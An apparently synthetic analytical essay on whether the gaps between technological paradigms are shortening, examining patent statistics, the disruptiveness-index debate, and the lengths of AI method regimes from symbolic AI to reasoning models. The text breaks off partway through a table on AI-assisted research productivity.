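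The long-wave literature's most useful estimate of how fast the gaps are shortening comes from the same work by Silverberg and Lehnert. In the lists they tested, the average rate at which major innovations arrived grew by between 0.5% and 1% a year, which means the average gap between them halved every 70 to 140 years. This estimate has a proper statistical test behind it, and it is seven to fourteen times slower than Kurzweil's halving every decade. It may still be too fast, because experts chose the innovations and probably remembered the recent ones better.

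Infrastructure shows even less change. Studies of transport and energy systems find that a new system often takes about 50 years to spread, and that the curves for successive systems are also about 50 years apart. Other technologies spread faster and arrive less regularly. Silverberg calls the 50-year spacing a mystery. One model he discusses partly explains it by relating the length of the cycles to how long the machines and buildings embodying each innovation last. Railways and electricity grids are extreme cases of lock-in, and faster research elsewhere doesn't make them wear out sooner.

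### General-purpose technologies

Some economists prefer to count the technologies themselves. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in the 1990s for a technology, such as electricity, that many industries use and that prompts further inventions in all of them. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar require it to be a single recognisable technology that starts with much room for improvement and eventually has many uses. They list 24, starting with farming.

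| Period | General-purpose technologies on the list | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 9000 BC to 1200 BC | Domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron | 7 |
| Middle Ages to the 1500s | Waterwheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing | 3 |
| Late 1700s to early 1800s | Steam engine, factory system | 2 |
| Rest of the 1800s | Railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity | 4 |
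| 1900s | Motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology | 7 |
| 2000s | Nanotechnology (expected) | 1 |

Arrivals clearly sped up over the whole span, from about one every 1,300 years in the first group to one every 14 years in the twentieth century. The recent acceleration is less certain. The list has four arrivals in the nineteenth century and seven in the twentieth, and if the underlying rate were the same in both, a split at least that lopsided towards the twentieth would occur by chance about 27% of the time. The list also divides recent technologies more finely than early ones. The engine and the motor vehicle are separate entries, as are mass production and lean production (Toyota's method of making cars with little stock), while all of crop farming is one entry.

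General-purpose technologies can arrive more often without becoming shorter-lived. Of the 23 that have already arrived, at least 18 are still in wide use, including the wheel, writing, printing and electricity. Newer technologies have mostly been used alongside older ones, as when computers run on electricity and aeroplanes have wheels.

The apparent fall in lifetimes among the five technologies that have largely gone is an example of right-censoring. Bronze was the leading metal for tools for about 1,600 years, the waterwheel drove machinery for over a thousand, and the three-masted ship carried ocean trade for roughly 400. The piston steam engine lasted about 170 years, and the steamship that began with iron hulls about 100. A technology that arrived around 1850 can be on this list only if it lasted less than 176 years, so the lifetimes listed had to get shorter towards the present. The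 railway is older than the iron steamship but is not on the list because it still runs.

### Counting patents per head

Patent records contain thousands of dated events for every one on these lists, and one study of patents finds the shortening that Kurzweil's claim requires. Ivanova and Leydesdorff (2015), in *Knowledge-generating Efficiency in Innovation Systems*, plotted American patents per million inhabitants from 1840 to 2013 and divided the graph into periods by its slope.

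| Period | Length | Yearly rise in patents per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–1945 | 105 years | 2.9 |
| 1945–1980 | 35 years | 3.7 |
| 1980–2006 | 25 years | 12.2 |
| From 2006 | unfinished | 74.1 |

They conclude that cycles in the production of knowledge keep getting shorter. Their "knowledge-generating paradigm" is the way a country organises research, not a technology. Before the Second World War, they argue, inventors mostly worked within single institutions. Afterwards universities and firms worked in pairs, and from about 1980 government joined them in a three-way arrangement that Leydesdorff had earlier named the Triple Helix.

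The model is meant to explain why each arrangement should yield more patents than the last. It measures an arrangement's capacity by the range of ways the partners can share the work. A single institution has a capacity of 1. Two partners can divide the work in any proportion, which the model represents as a quarter of a circle with a length of π/2, or 1.57. This is fairly close to the 1.3-fold rise in the graph's slope after 1945. Three partners correspond to an eighth of the surface of a sphere, whose area is also π/2. The model therefore predicted no gain from adding government, but the slope had more than tripled.

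Ivanova and Leydesdorff deal with this by assuming that groups of three reproduce themselves at smaller scales. For example, a university and a firm create a spin-off company, which forms its own smaller group of three, and so on. Adding up all the copies multiplies the capacity by up to 3.3, and the measured ratio was 3.24. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they added the copying after the simpler version had failed on the same data.

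The forecasts come from a separate step that has little to do with the model. In the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number is the sum of the previous two. Dividing a number by those one, two, three, four and five places after it gives ratios that settle at 0.618, 0.382, 0.236, 0.145 and 0.09. The second and third cycles were 0.33 and 0.24 times as long as the first, and the paper matches these figures to the second and third ratios. It then multiplies the first cycle's 105 years by the fourth ratio to get 15 years, which puts the next change of paradigm in 2021, and by the fifth to get nine and a half years, which puts the one after in 2030.

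Several things are wrong with this. Nothing explains why the first ratio, 0.618, has no cycle of its own. Two approximate matches are also very little evidence. The ratios and the forecast both depend on a first cycle of 105 years, which Ivanova and Leydesdorff get by starting in 1840, though the patent office's annual counts go back to 1790. Starting in 1790 would make the first cycle 155 years long, the ratios would no longer match, and the forecast would move from 2021 to about 2028.

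The series also has a consequence that they don't draw. Each Fibonacci ratio is 0.618 times the one before, so the remaining cycles add up to a finite total:

$$105 \times \frac{0.618^4}{1 - 0.618} \approx 40 \text{ years}$$

The pattern is hyperbolic. If it continued from 2006, a country would pass through infinitely many ways of organising research by 2046, which is within a year of Kurzweil's date for the singularity. The pattern can't continue that long, because no society could reorganise its universities every few weeks.

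The first forecast can now be checked, at least against the kind of evidence it was based on. The patent office granted about 278,000 invention patents in 2013, 354,000 in 2019, 327,000 in 2021 and 324,000 in 2024. Per million Americans, that is roughly 880, 1,080, 985 and 950. If the rate per million had kept rising by 74 a year after 2013, it would have reached about 1,470 by 2021. The slope did change at around the forecast date, but from a steep rise to a slight fall, whereas under the theory each new paradigm should be more productive than the last. Either the change forecast for 2021 didn't happen or patents per head don't reflect it.

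There is good reason to think that the steepening in the table doesn't reflect new ways of producing knowledge. The numerator includes patents granted to foreigners, while the denominator is the population of the United States. Foreigners received about a fifth of American patents in the early 1960s and more than half by 2008. Part of the steepening therefore comes from the growth of Japanese, Korean and German firms that sold to Americans. Changes in patent law and in how eagerly firms apply for patents would also alter the slope, even if the way knowledge is produced stayed the same.

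### A peak in 1873

Depending on how it is measured, innovation per head can also show the opposite trend. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner took some 7,200 major innovations from a reference history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. He found that the rate peaked in 1873 and had been falling since. He estimated that by 2005 it had fallen to about seven important innovations per billion people a year, roughly the rate in 1600, and that by 2024 it would reach the rate of the early Middle Ages. His second measure, American patents per head, peaked around 1916.

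Later data weaken the patent half of the argument, since grants to American residents alone passed the 1916 level per head in the 2010s. On the innovation half, John Smart, who studies accelerating change, replied in the same journal that a growing share of innovation takes place inside machines and systems, where the compilers of histories are unlikely to notice it. That is plausible for software and chip design, but it also makes the claim of acceleration hard to test. Modis, who also commented, had already been led by his own milestones to think that the pace of change had peaked around 1990, more than a century after Huebner's date.

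Dividing by population is also the wrong way to measure how quickly successors arrive. Seven innovations per billion people a year comes to about 45 a year for the world of 2005, compared with about four a year for the 550 million people alive in 1600. Innovations therefore arrived about twelve times as often in 2005, although each person was no more inventive. The fall in Huebner's per-person rate is evidence that research is getting harder or that historians overlook recent work, but not that successors arrive more slowly.

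### Patents that changed what came after

Most patents cover small improvements, so raw counts are a poor measure of new approaches. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou and colleagues identified important American patents since 1840 by their wording. A patent scores highly if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that it introduced ideas others took up. They call the highest-scoring patents breakthroughs.

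Breakthroughs came in three waves. Electricity and transport dominated the first, in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity the second, in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications the third, after 1980. The middles of the first two waves are about 45 years apart, and the third started at least 50 years after the middle of the second, so the gaps didn't shrink. Two gaps can't establish a trend, but no one with a theory about waves chose these.

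Another measure, technology cycle time, is the median age of the earlier patents cited on a patent's front page. A shorter cycle time means that inventors are building on more recent work, which suggests that the field is turning over faster. In *Measuring the Pace of Technological Progress*, Kayal (1999) tested the measure on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. In 1986, researchers discovered a new family of superconductors that work at higher temperatures. For patents on that family, cycle time fell from 10.2 years in 1989 to 3.9 in 1994, as one would expect in a field that had suddenly become active.

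In semiconductors, the field that Kurzweil's case depends on most, cycle time did not fall over the period as a whole, even though chips were improving rapidly throughout. Among American patents, it rose from 4.8 years in 1979 to 6.4 in 1984, then fell to 5.4 by 1994. Kayal's data end in 1994 and cover only two fields, so they can't show a trend for technology in general. In science, cycles have been getting longer. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, report that papers cited older work in 2010 than in 1945, and that the shift was large compared with other changes in how scientists work.

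Cycle time is an awkward stand-in for lifetimes anyway. High-temperature superconductors had one of the shortest cycles in Kayal's study, yet hospital scanners still use the older kind. Inventors were quickly replacing each other's ideas within an approach that had not won its market. The measure also depends on how fast patenting grows. Suppose that inventors cite old patents less and less, at a rate of 10% a year of age, and that the number of patents grows at rate $g$. The median age of a cited patent is then

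$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.10 + g},$$

which is 6.3 years if patenting grows by 1% a year and 4.3 if it grows by 6%. A patent boom would shorten cycle time by a third even though nothing became obsolete any sooner.

### Are new patents less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published an analysis in *Nature* of about 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They found that new work had become steadily less likely to displace the work it builds on. If they are right, this would suggest that existing approaches are keeping their place for longer.

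Their measure, the CD index, looks at the patents (or papers) that appear in the five years after a given patent. Let $N_F$ be the number that cite the new patent but none of its sources, $N_B$ the number that cite both, and $N_R$ the number that cite only the sources. Then

$$CD = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}.$$

A score of 1 means that later patents cite the new patent but none of its sources, and −1 means that they all cite both. If 12 later patents cite only the new one, four cite both and four cite only the sources, the score is (12 − 4)/20, or 0.4.

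The average score fell by more than three-quarters for patents between 1980 and 2010, and by more than nine-tenths for papers between 1945 and 2010. Changes in citing habits explain some of this. If another 20 later patents cite the old sources simply because inventors now list more references, the score in the example halves to 0.2, even though inventors regard the new patent no differently. Park and colleagues adjusted for such habits in several ways and still found a decline.

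Holst, Algaba and colleagues proposed a simpler cause in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). If a database is missing a patent's references, then $N_B$ and $N_R$ are both zero, and the score is exactly 1. The patent in the example would jump from 0.4 to 1. A bug in the plotting software had left such cases (972,161 papers and 142,362 patents) out of the original paper's histograms, although the averages included them. Missing references are more common in old records, so the average falls as record-keeping improves. The team checked 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as citing nothing, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

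Without the hidden cases, the decline almost vanished for papers and became much smaller for patents. The remaining decline in patents matters here because they are the half of the data that concerns technology.

Park and colleagues replied that the critics' database was faulty. About a fifth of the records they could match were not research, and the records included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several children's books, which cite nothing. The database used for the original study contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had checked, and it had the references right for 45 of them. After removing every entry without references from the critics' data, they still found that the average paper's score fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. With the critics' statistical correction, the average patent's score fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010, slightly more than the difference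 in score between an average patent and the landmark patents on a list compiled by Kelly and colleagues.

In August 2026, *Nature* published the critique under a milder title, which says that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline, along with a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2026). INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that his team had refuted the criticism, while Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026) presented its researchers' article as a correction of the original. *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, a news article on the exchange, emphasized the critics' view that most of the decline disappears once the data are fixed.

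*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Many of the studies apply the same index to overlapping databases, and Park, Leahey and Funk helped compile the list, so it is weaker evidence than 105 independent studies would be. Some of the studies use other evidence, such as how fast a field's central concepts change. One, covering millions of physics and social-science papers, found that this rate fell by about 16% between 1965 and 2016. Several others find that disruptiveness has risen in young or fast-moving fields, including AI.

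A more basic objection is that the index measures the wrong thing. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue this in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, a critique of a *Science* study that used the index to link innovation to scientists' ages. The index records only whether later authors cite a work with its sources or without them. Landmark patents do score higher than ordinary ones on average (0.27 against 0.12), so the index partly reflects importance. But inventors could cite a useful chip improvement without its sources while still building the same kind of chip.

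The most defensible reading of the patent evidence is that the average patent's disruptiveness fell, but by less than first reported. The time between successive paradigms depends on how many disruptive inventions appear each year, regardless of how many ordinary ones do. The original 2023 paper found that the yearly number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed roughly constant while the total grew enormously. If that finding survives the corrections to the data, the average fell because minor work multiplied, and major departures arrive about as often as they did decades ago.

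## How long AI's own regimes have lasted

Artificial intelligence, the effort to get computers to do things that otherwise take human intelligence, is another lineage. It has changed methods often enough that several regimes have ended, but their lengths depend heavily on how broadly one defines a regime.

AI has had three broad approaches. In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules for a program to apply. In statistical machine learning, the program learns patterns from data, usually using features that people have chosen. In deep learning, a neural network (many layers of simple connected units) learns the features as well.

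The middle level is the network's architecture. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image. Recurrent networks process a text one word at a time and carry information forward from earlier words. Transformers compare all the words in a passage with each other directly.

At the fine level, a regime is the method that brings most of the improvement at a given time. From about 2020, that was pretraining on ever more text, which teaches a model to predict the next word. From September 2024, it was reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model attempts problems and is trained to favor the approaches that led to correct answers.

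| Level | Regime | Began with | Ended with | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Symbolic AI | Dartmouth workshop that named the field, 1956 | Statistical methods overtake grammars in language research, 1997 | 41 |
| Broad | Statistical machine learning | The same change, 1997 | AlexNet, a neural network, wins an image-recognition contest, 2012 | 15 |
| Broad | Deep learning | AlexNet, 2012 | unfinished | 14+ |
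| Middle, images | Convolutional networks | AlexNet, 2012 | Their share of papers starts to fall, about 2021 | 9 |
| Middle, language | Recurrent networks | They take the lead in language papers, 2016 | Google's BERT, a transformer, overtakes them, 2020 | 4 |
| Middle, language | Transformers | BERT takes the lead, 2020 | unfinished | 6+ |
| Fine | New designs and training methods | AlexNet, 2012 | OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, 2020 | 8 |
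| Fine | Scaling up pretraining | GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | 4 |
| Fine | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | unfinished | 2+ |

At the broad level, lifetimes seem to be getting shorter. They fell from 41 years to 15, which is a halving about every 28 years. At that pace, deep learning would have led for about ten years, until around 2022, but it still leads in December 2026. If lifetimes halved every ten years, it would have led for five.

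The 15-year estimate is also uncertain. Statistical methods gradually replaced rules between about 1990, when IBM researchers published a statistical approach to translation, and the early 2000s. Deep learning took over image recognition in 2012 but language research only around 2016. The statistical regime therefore lasted somewhere between 10 and 26 years, and deep learning may already have outlasted it.

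At the middle level, transformers have led in language for longer than the recurrent networks they displaced. Publication dates show no shortening either. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the best-known recurrent design (long short-term memory, or LSTM) in 1997, and Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. The gaps are 8 and 20 years, and nine years have passed since the transformer paper. The gap between AlexNet's win in 2012 and the transformer paper is only five years, but that compares a competition win with a publication.

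Regimes get steadily shorter only at the fine level. Their length fell from nearly eight years to a little over four, a halving about every nine years, which is close to Kurzweil's rate. But that trend rests on two finished regimes. If it continued, the third, reinforcement learning, would last about three years. It has led for two and a quarter, so it is too early to tell whether the pattern holds.

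The third regime's start in September 2024 is disputed. The first boundary follows Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, who called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). His age of scaling continues through September 2024 without a break.

### Dating the regimes from papers

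The best-known attempt to measure the rise and fall of AI methods is *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), published by MIT Technology Review. Hao and her colleagues counted the words in every abstract in arXiv's artificial-intelligence section up to November 2018. Terms from symbolic AI, such as "logic" and "rule", declined the most, while "data" and "network" became more common.

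The data show three shifts. Machine learning replaced systems built on hand-written knowledge in the late 1990s and early 2000s, neural networks pulled ahead of other learning methods from the early 2010s, and reinforcement learning gained ground in the last few years covered.

The article then went beyond its data by assigning a dominant technique to each decade, beginning with neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, and concluding that the era of deep learning "may soon come to an end". The archive's AI section starts in 1993, so word counts can't support the first half of that list. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Hao quotes, thought the 2020s should be no different from earlier decades.

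| Decade | Reigning technique, according to Hao | The same list at the broad level |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks | Neural networks |
| 1970s | Symbolic approaches | Symbolic AI |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based systems | Symbolic AI |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks | Statistical machine learning |
| 2000s | Support vector machines | Statistical machine learning |
| 2010s | Neural networks | Neural networks |

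Each regime on the list lasts ten years, so they aren't getting shorter even if the list's divisions are right. But knowledge-based systems were a kind of symbolic AI, and Bayesian networks and support vector machines were both statistical methods. Merging the related ones gives regimes of roughly 10 to 20 years, followed by a neural-network regime that has lasted 14 years so far.

The third shift might have suggested that reinforcement learning, the rising method of 2018, would replace deep learning. Reinforcement learning did become central to the field, but as an extra stage in training neural networks, especially language models.

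*Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers one field, computational linguistics, in more detail and over a longer period. It uses the full text of papers from the field's main annual conference between 1979 and 2020. It links two algorithms whenever the same paper mentions both, then ranks each year's algorithms by their place in the resulting network.

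Grammars, which are sets of rules for how sentences fit together, led for at least 18 years, until 1996 (the data begin with them already in the lead). Statistical methods led for 19 years, from 1997 to 2015. Neural networks have now led for about ten years. The first to lead were recurrent networks, which took over in 2016. BERT, another neural network, replaced them in 2020, less than two years after Google released it.

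The same data can test whether individual algorithms are being replaced faster. When algorithms are ranked by how many others they appeared alongside, there were eight spells at the top in the 18 years to 1996, averaging 2.3 years each. The next 19 years had seven spells, averaging 2.7 years. The last five years had three, averaging 1.7, but the data end one year into BERT's spell. The longest spell was eight years, for support vector machines from 2008 to 2015, so turnover had slowed just before neural networks arrived.

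Counting mentions makes old regimes look longer-lived than they were. Researchers kept citing the support vector machine, which sorts items into classes by finding the widest gap between them, after they had stopped relying on it. *Exploring Motivations for Algorithm Mention in the Domain of Natural Language Processing* (2026) classified the reasons for mentioning an algorithm. Between 2007 and 2014, a growing share of papers mentioned support vector machines for a single purpose, especially to use them or to compare something else with them. According to the study, this was because the method had become mainly a baseline for newer ones to beat. If so, the statistical regime in language research ended somewhat before 2016.

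Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from across science, published from 1990 to 2025, for 255 techniques and found 4.9 million papers that named at least one. Deep learning began to grow exponentially after 2015, three years after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Convolutional networks dominated until 2021 and then declined, while large language models grew fastest after 2022.

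Méndez Isla and colleagues attribute the decline to transformers, which made convolutional networks redundant for many tasks. But their figures are shares of a growing total, so many new papers about chatbots would lower convolutional networks' share even if nobody had stopped using them on medical images.

Their counts also show that a new regime at the frontier may change ordinary practice very little. Over the whole period the most common technique was logistic regression, a simple statistical method that appears in 11% of the papers, compared with 4% for deep learning. Logistic regression's share has fallen since 2016, but many medical researchers still use it because they can see how it reaches its result.

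Comparing two lists of popular methods can make turnover look far greater than it was. *The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited* (2017) extracted the ten leading topics from about 54,000 abstracts published between 2007 and 2016, and only support vector machines also appeared on a well-known top-ten list from 2007. But experts chose the earlier list and included only algorithms, while the later one has entries such as "data set" and "objective function". The study attributes the small overlap partly to this difference in method and partly to the comeback of neural networks.

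*Topic Space Trajectories* (2020) found that interest in neural networks faded as support vector machines rose in the mid-1990s, and later returned. How long the paradigm has lasted therefore depends on whether deep learning counts as a continuation of it. If it does, the paradigm goes back decades, with an interruption. Anyone who considers deep learning a new paradigm has to explain why its basic training method, which adjusts each connection according to its share of the error, dates from before the interruption.

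### Seven weeks at the top

Some recent data show very rapid turnover, but only among individual models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead then changed hands 17 times. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the second-longest leader, OpenAI's o1, led for just over three months.

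As far as their makers have disclosed, all these models are pretrained transformers. Their leads are short because several firms are improving the same approach at once, much as rival makers kept renewing the IBM-compatible personal computer. A company that has built its product on one model may reasonably care about seven-week leads, but they are not evidence of how long transformers will last.

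### Did reasoning models start a new paradigm?

Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The first two, o1-mini and o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. With a score of 136.6, o1-mini was 6.6 points above the previous best model, more than a year's progress at the slower rate.

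Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the break more carefully. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fit. The first measure was the index itself, and the second combined mathematics tests. The third, the time horizon from the research organisation METR, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The fourth, WeirdML, sets unusual machine-learning problems and allows five attempts without outside tools.

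On the first three measures, two straight lines, one for each kind of model, fit the data best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so the data can't firmly distinguish a single step from a continuing speed-up. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with a century of computing data. Epoch AI also notes that the three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, which are easy targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers automatically.

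The timing fits less well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration of the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and the acceleration of METR's time horizon to October 2024. In Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the index rises by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 points a year afterward. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, argues that the faster trend in time horizons began around February or March 2024 and that several models without built-in reasoning follow it.

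Epoch AI's own table supports the objection. Among models without reasoning training, the best score rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then 11 points by GPT-4.5 in February 2025 (137.6). The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no gain with one nearly as fast as the reasoning models' 14 points a year. The slow first year may partly be an artefact, because GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when it appeared and its score is uncertain by several points either way. Even so, much of the speed-up seems to have begun before September 2024.

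Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out that these models also do better partly because they think for longer on each answer, not only because of how they were trained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor, and its extended-thinking mode multiplies that by another ten to twenty.

It is unclear whether the faster pace will last. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer grow from a small base. The newest estimate suggests otherwise. The website Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment dated 5 November 2026, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled.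 This estimate covers only one company and partly reflects AI systems helping with the research. METR added that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

Reasoning models are still not a new paradigm at the broad or middle level. They are neural networks, nearly all of them transformers, and their training still begins with pretraining. Reinforcement learning was added to pretraining and did not replace it, much as flash-memory makers extended their technology by stacking layers of silicon.

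The best opposing argument uses Kuhn's sense of the word, in which a paradigm settles which problems are worth working on. Pretraining rewards a model for imitating text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for getting something right, and developers have shifted their effort towards tasks with checkable answers. This change in the principle of training justifies a boundary in September 2024 at the fine level, provided that comparable changes in earlier decades also count as boundaries, such as the methods that first made very deep networks trainable.

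### Who says the present approach is ending

LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is a persistent critic of large language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported on 9 July that he considers them a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. A world model learns how its surroundings behave so that it can predict the results of an action before taking it.

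In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (12 October 2026), LeCun granted that language models excel at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most information about the real world is not predictable. He pointed to the lack of fully autonomous cars and of robots that can do what a ten-year-old can.

The second part of Yann LeCun's argument compares the data in text with the data a child sees, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on 30 November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. All the public text on the internet comes to roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the child has also received roughly 100 terabytes through sight. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

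The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical and a terabyte of video may contain much less new information than a terabyte of text. It also concerns what a model learns from, so it doesn't count against training a transformer on video. Developers already train leading models on images as well as text.

LeCun's proposed alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of the exact words or pixels. The versions Meta published while he worked there were transformers. His argument therefore concerns the middle and fine levels (the objective and the data), and if he is right, the broad regime of deep learning continues.

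World models are in what Anderson and Tushman call an era of ferment, in which no design has yet become dominant. Some developers follow LeCun's approach, while others reconstruct the scene pixel by pixel. According to a Chinese overview, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that the term "world model" has come to stand for every shortcoming of current AI.

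Sutskever's claim is narrower. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025 that the years from 2026 would be another age of research. This concerns the fine level, where the next gains will come from, and his own company, Safe Superintelligence, could find those gains within the present architecture. Both he and LeCun run companies that depend on the leading laboratories having missed something, and those laboratories depend on the opposite.

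MIT Technology Review, which published the 2019 forecast, now favors continuity. TechTarget (2026) reports that the magazine's editors put "LLMs+" on their list of the ten things that matter in AI this year, reasoning that large language models may be followed by more large language models. One possible addition is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each input. The editors' claim is also about the middle level, and it doesn't contradict Sutskever, since a new source of gains could come as an addition to large language models.

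Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes over AI's future rest largely on rival views of how technology has developed, more than on the technology itself. Part of the dispute between LeCun and the makers of language models disappears once it is clear how broadly each is defining a paradigm. They all expect to build their systems out of neural networks, but they still disagree on the empirical question of whether additions to a language model can give it a reliable grasp of the physical world.

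## What shorter lifetimes would imply for current AI methods

If paradigms are getting shorter-lived at a steady rate, we can estimate how long an AI regime will last from that rate, the regime's starting date, and the length of one earlier regime. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate and just as heavily on the choice of earlier regime.

### The arithmetic for two AI regimes

Take an invented regime that began in 1960 and lasted 30 years. If lifetimes shorten by 2% a year, a regime that begins in year $t$ should last

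$$L(t) = 30\,e^{-0.02\,(t-1960)}$$

years. If lifetimes halve every decade, it should last $30 \times 2^{-(t-1960)/10}$ years. The table applies both rules to deep learning, which took the lead in 2012, and to reinforcement learning for reasoning, which did so in 2024.

| Assumption | Regime begun in 2012 | Regime begun in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No trend | 30 years | 30 years |
| Lifetimes shorten by 2% a year | 10.6 years | 8.3 years |
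| Lifetimes halve every decade | 10 months | 4 months |
| Age in 2026 | 14 years | 2 years |

Deep learning has outlasted both of the shorter average lifetimes, 10.6 years and ten months, but it is much stronger evidence against the ten-month figure. The formulas give averages, and individual regimes vary around them. If lifetimes are exponentially distributed with an average of 10.6 years, about 27% of regimes reach their fourteenth year, so deep learning's age is unsurprising. With an average of ten months, the chance is about one in 28 million. An average below 4.7 years would give deep learning less than a 5% chance of reaching its present age. If lifetimes started at 30 years in 1960 and halved every 19 years, they would fall to 4.7 years by 2012. Deep learning alone can therefore rule out only a faster decline than that.

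Even if the 2% trend is real, it does not imply that deep learning is overdue to end. If lifetimes are exponentially distributed, a regime's age does not affect how much longer it is expected to last, and one that has lasted 14 years has on average another 10.6 to go. If lifetimes instead cluster tightly around their average, age does matter, but deep learning's 14 years are then stronger evidence against the trend.

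Whether lifetimes seem to be falling faster than 2% a year depends on how finely we divide AI's history into regimes. Scaling up pretraining led from 2020 to 2024. With a starting lifetime of 30 years, the 2% rule gives nine years for a regime begun in 2020, which would suggest that lifetimes are falling much faster than 2% a year. But the 30-year figure fits broad approaches such as symbolic AI, and scaling up pretraining is a narrower regime. If dividing the 1960s as finely as the 2020s gave a regime of ten years, the same rule would give three years for 2020, and pretraining led for longer than that.

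The two starting lengths imply lifetimes of 8.3 and 2.8 years for the regime that began in 2024. Its current age is consistent with either, but not with the four-month figure, which would give it less than a 1% chance of lasting two years.

### Why AI may not follow the historical trend

Any historical trend in paradigm lifetimes comes mostly from fields in which research effort grew by a few per cent a year. The number of researchers needed to keep chips improving, for example, has risen 18-fold since the early 1970s, or roughly 7% a year. Research effort in AI has grown much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff at the leading AI laboratories doubled or tripled every year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, a laboratory's staff grows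 18-fold in roughly three or four years.

Suppose a paradigm takes a fixed amount of work to use up, equal to 50 years of research at the current level of staffing. If effort grows by 7% a year, researchers finish that work in 22 years. If it triples every year, they finish in less than four. Growth shortens lifetimes only while it continues, and no laboratory can triple its staff every year for long. Deep learning has also kept its lead through the whole expansion, so a paradigm may contain much more work than people would have guessed in 2012.

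The second reason is that AI systems now do some of the research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models, but no system can yet design and build its own successor, and such a system is not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues compile the available measurements of how much AI helps.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
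|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive | People rate their own work |
| Anthropic's survey of its staff, April 2026 | about 4 times as productive | The same, and very likely too high |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8 times the 2024 level | Lines of code are a poor measure of progress |
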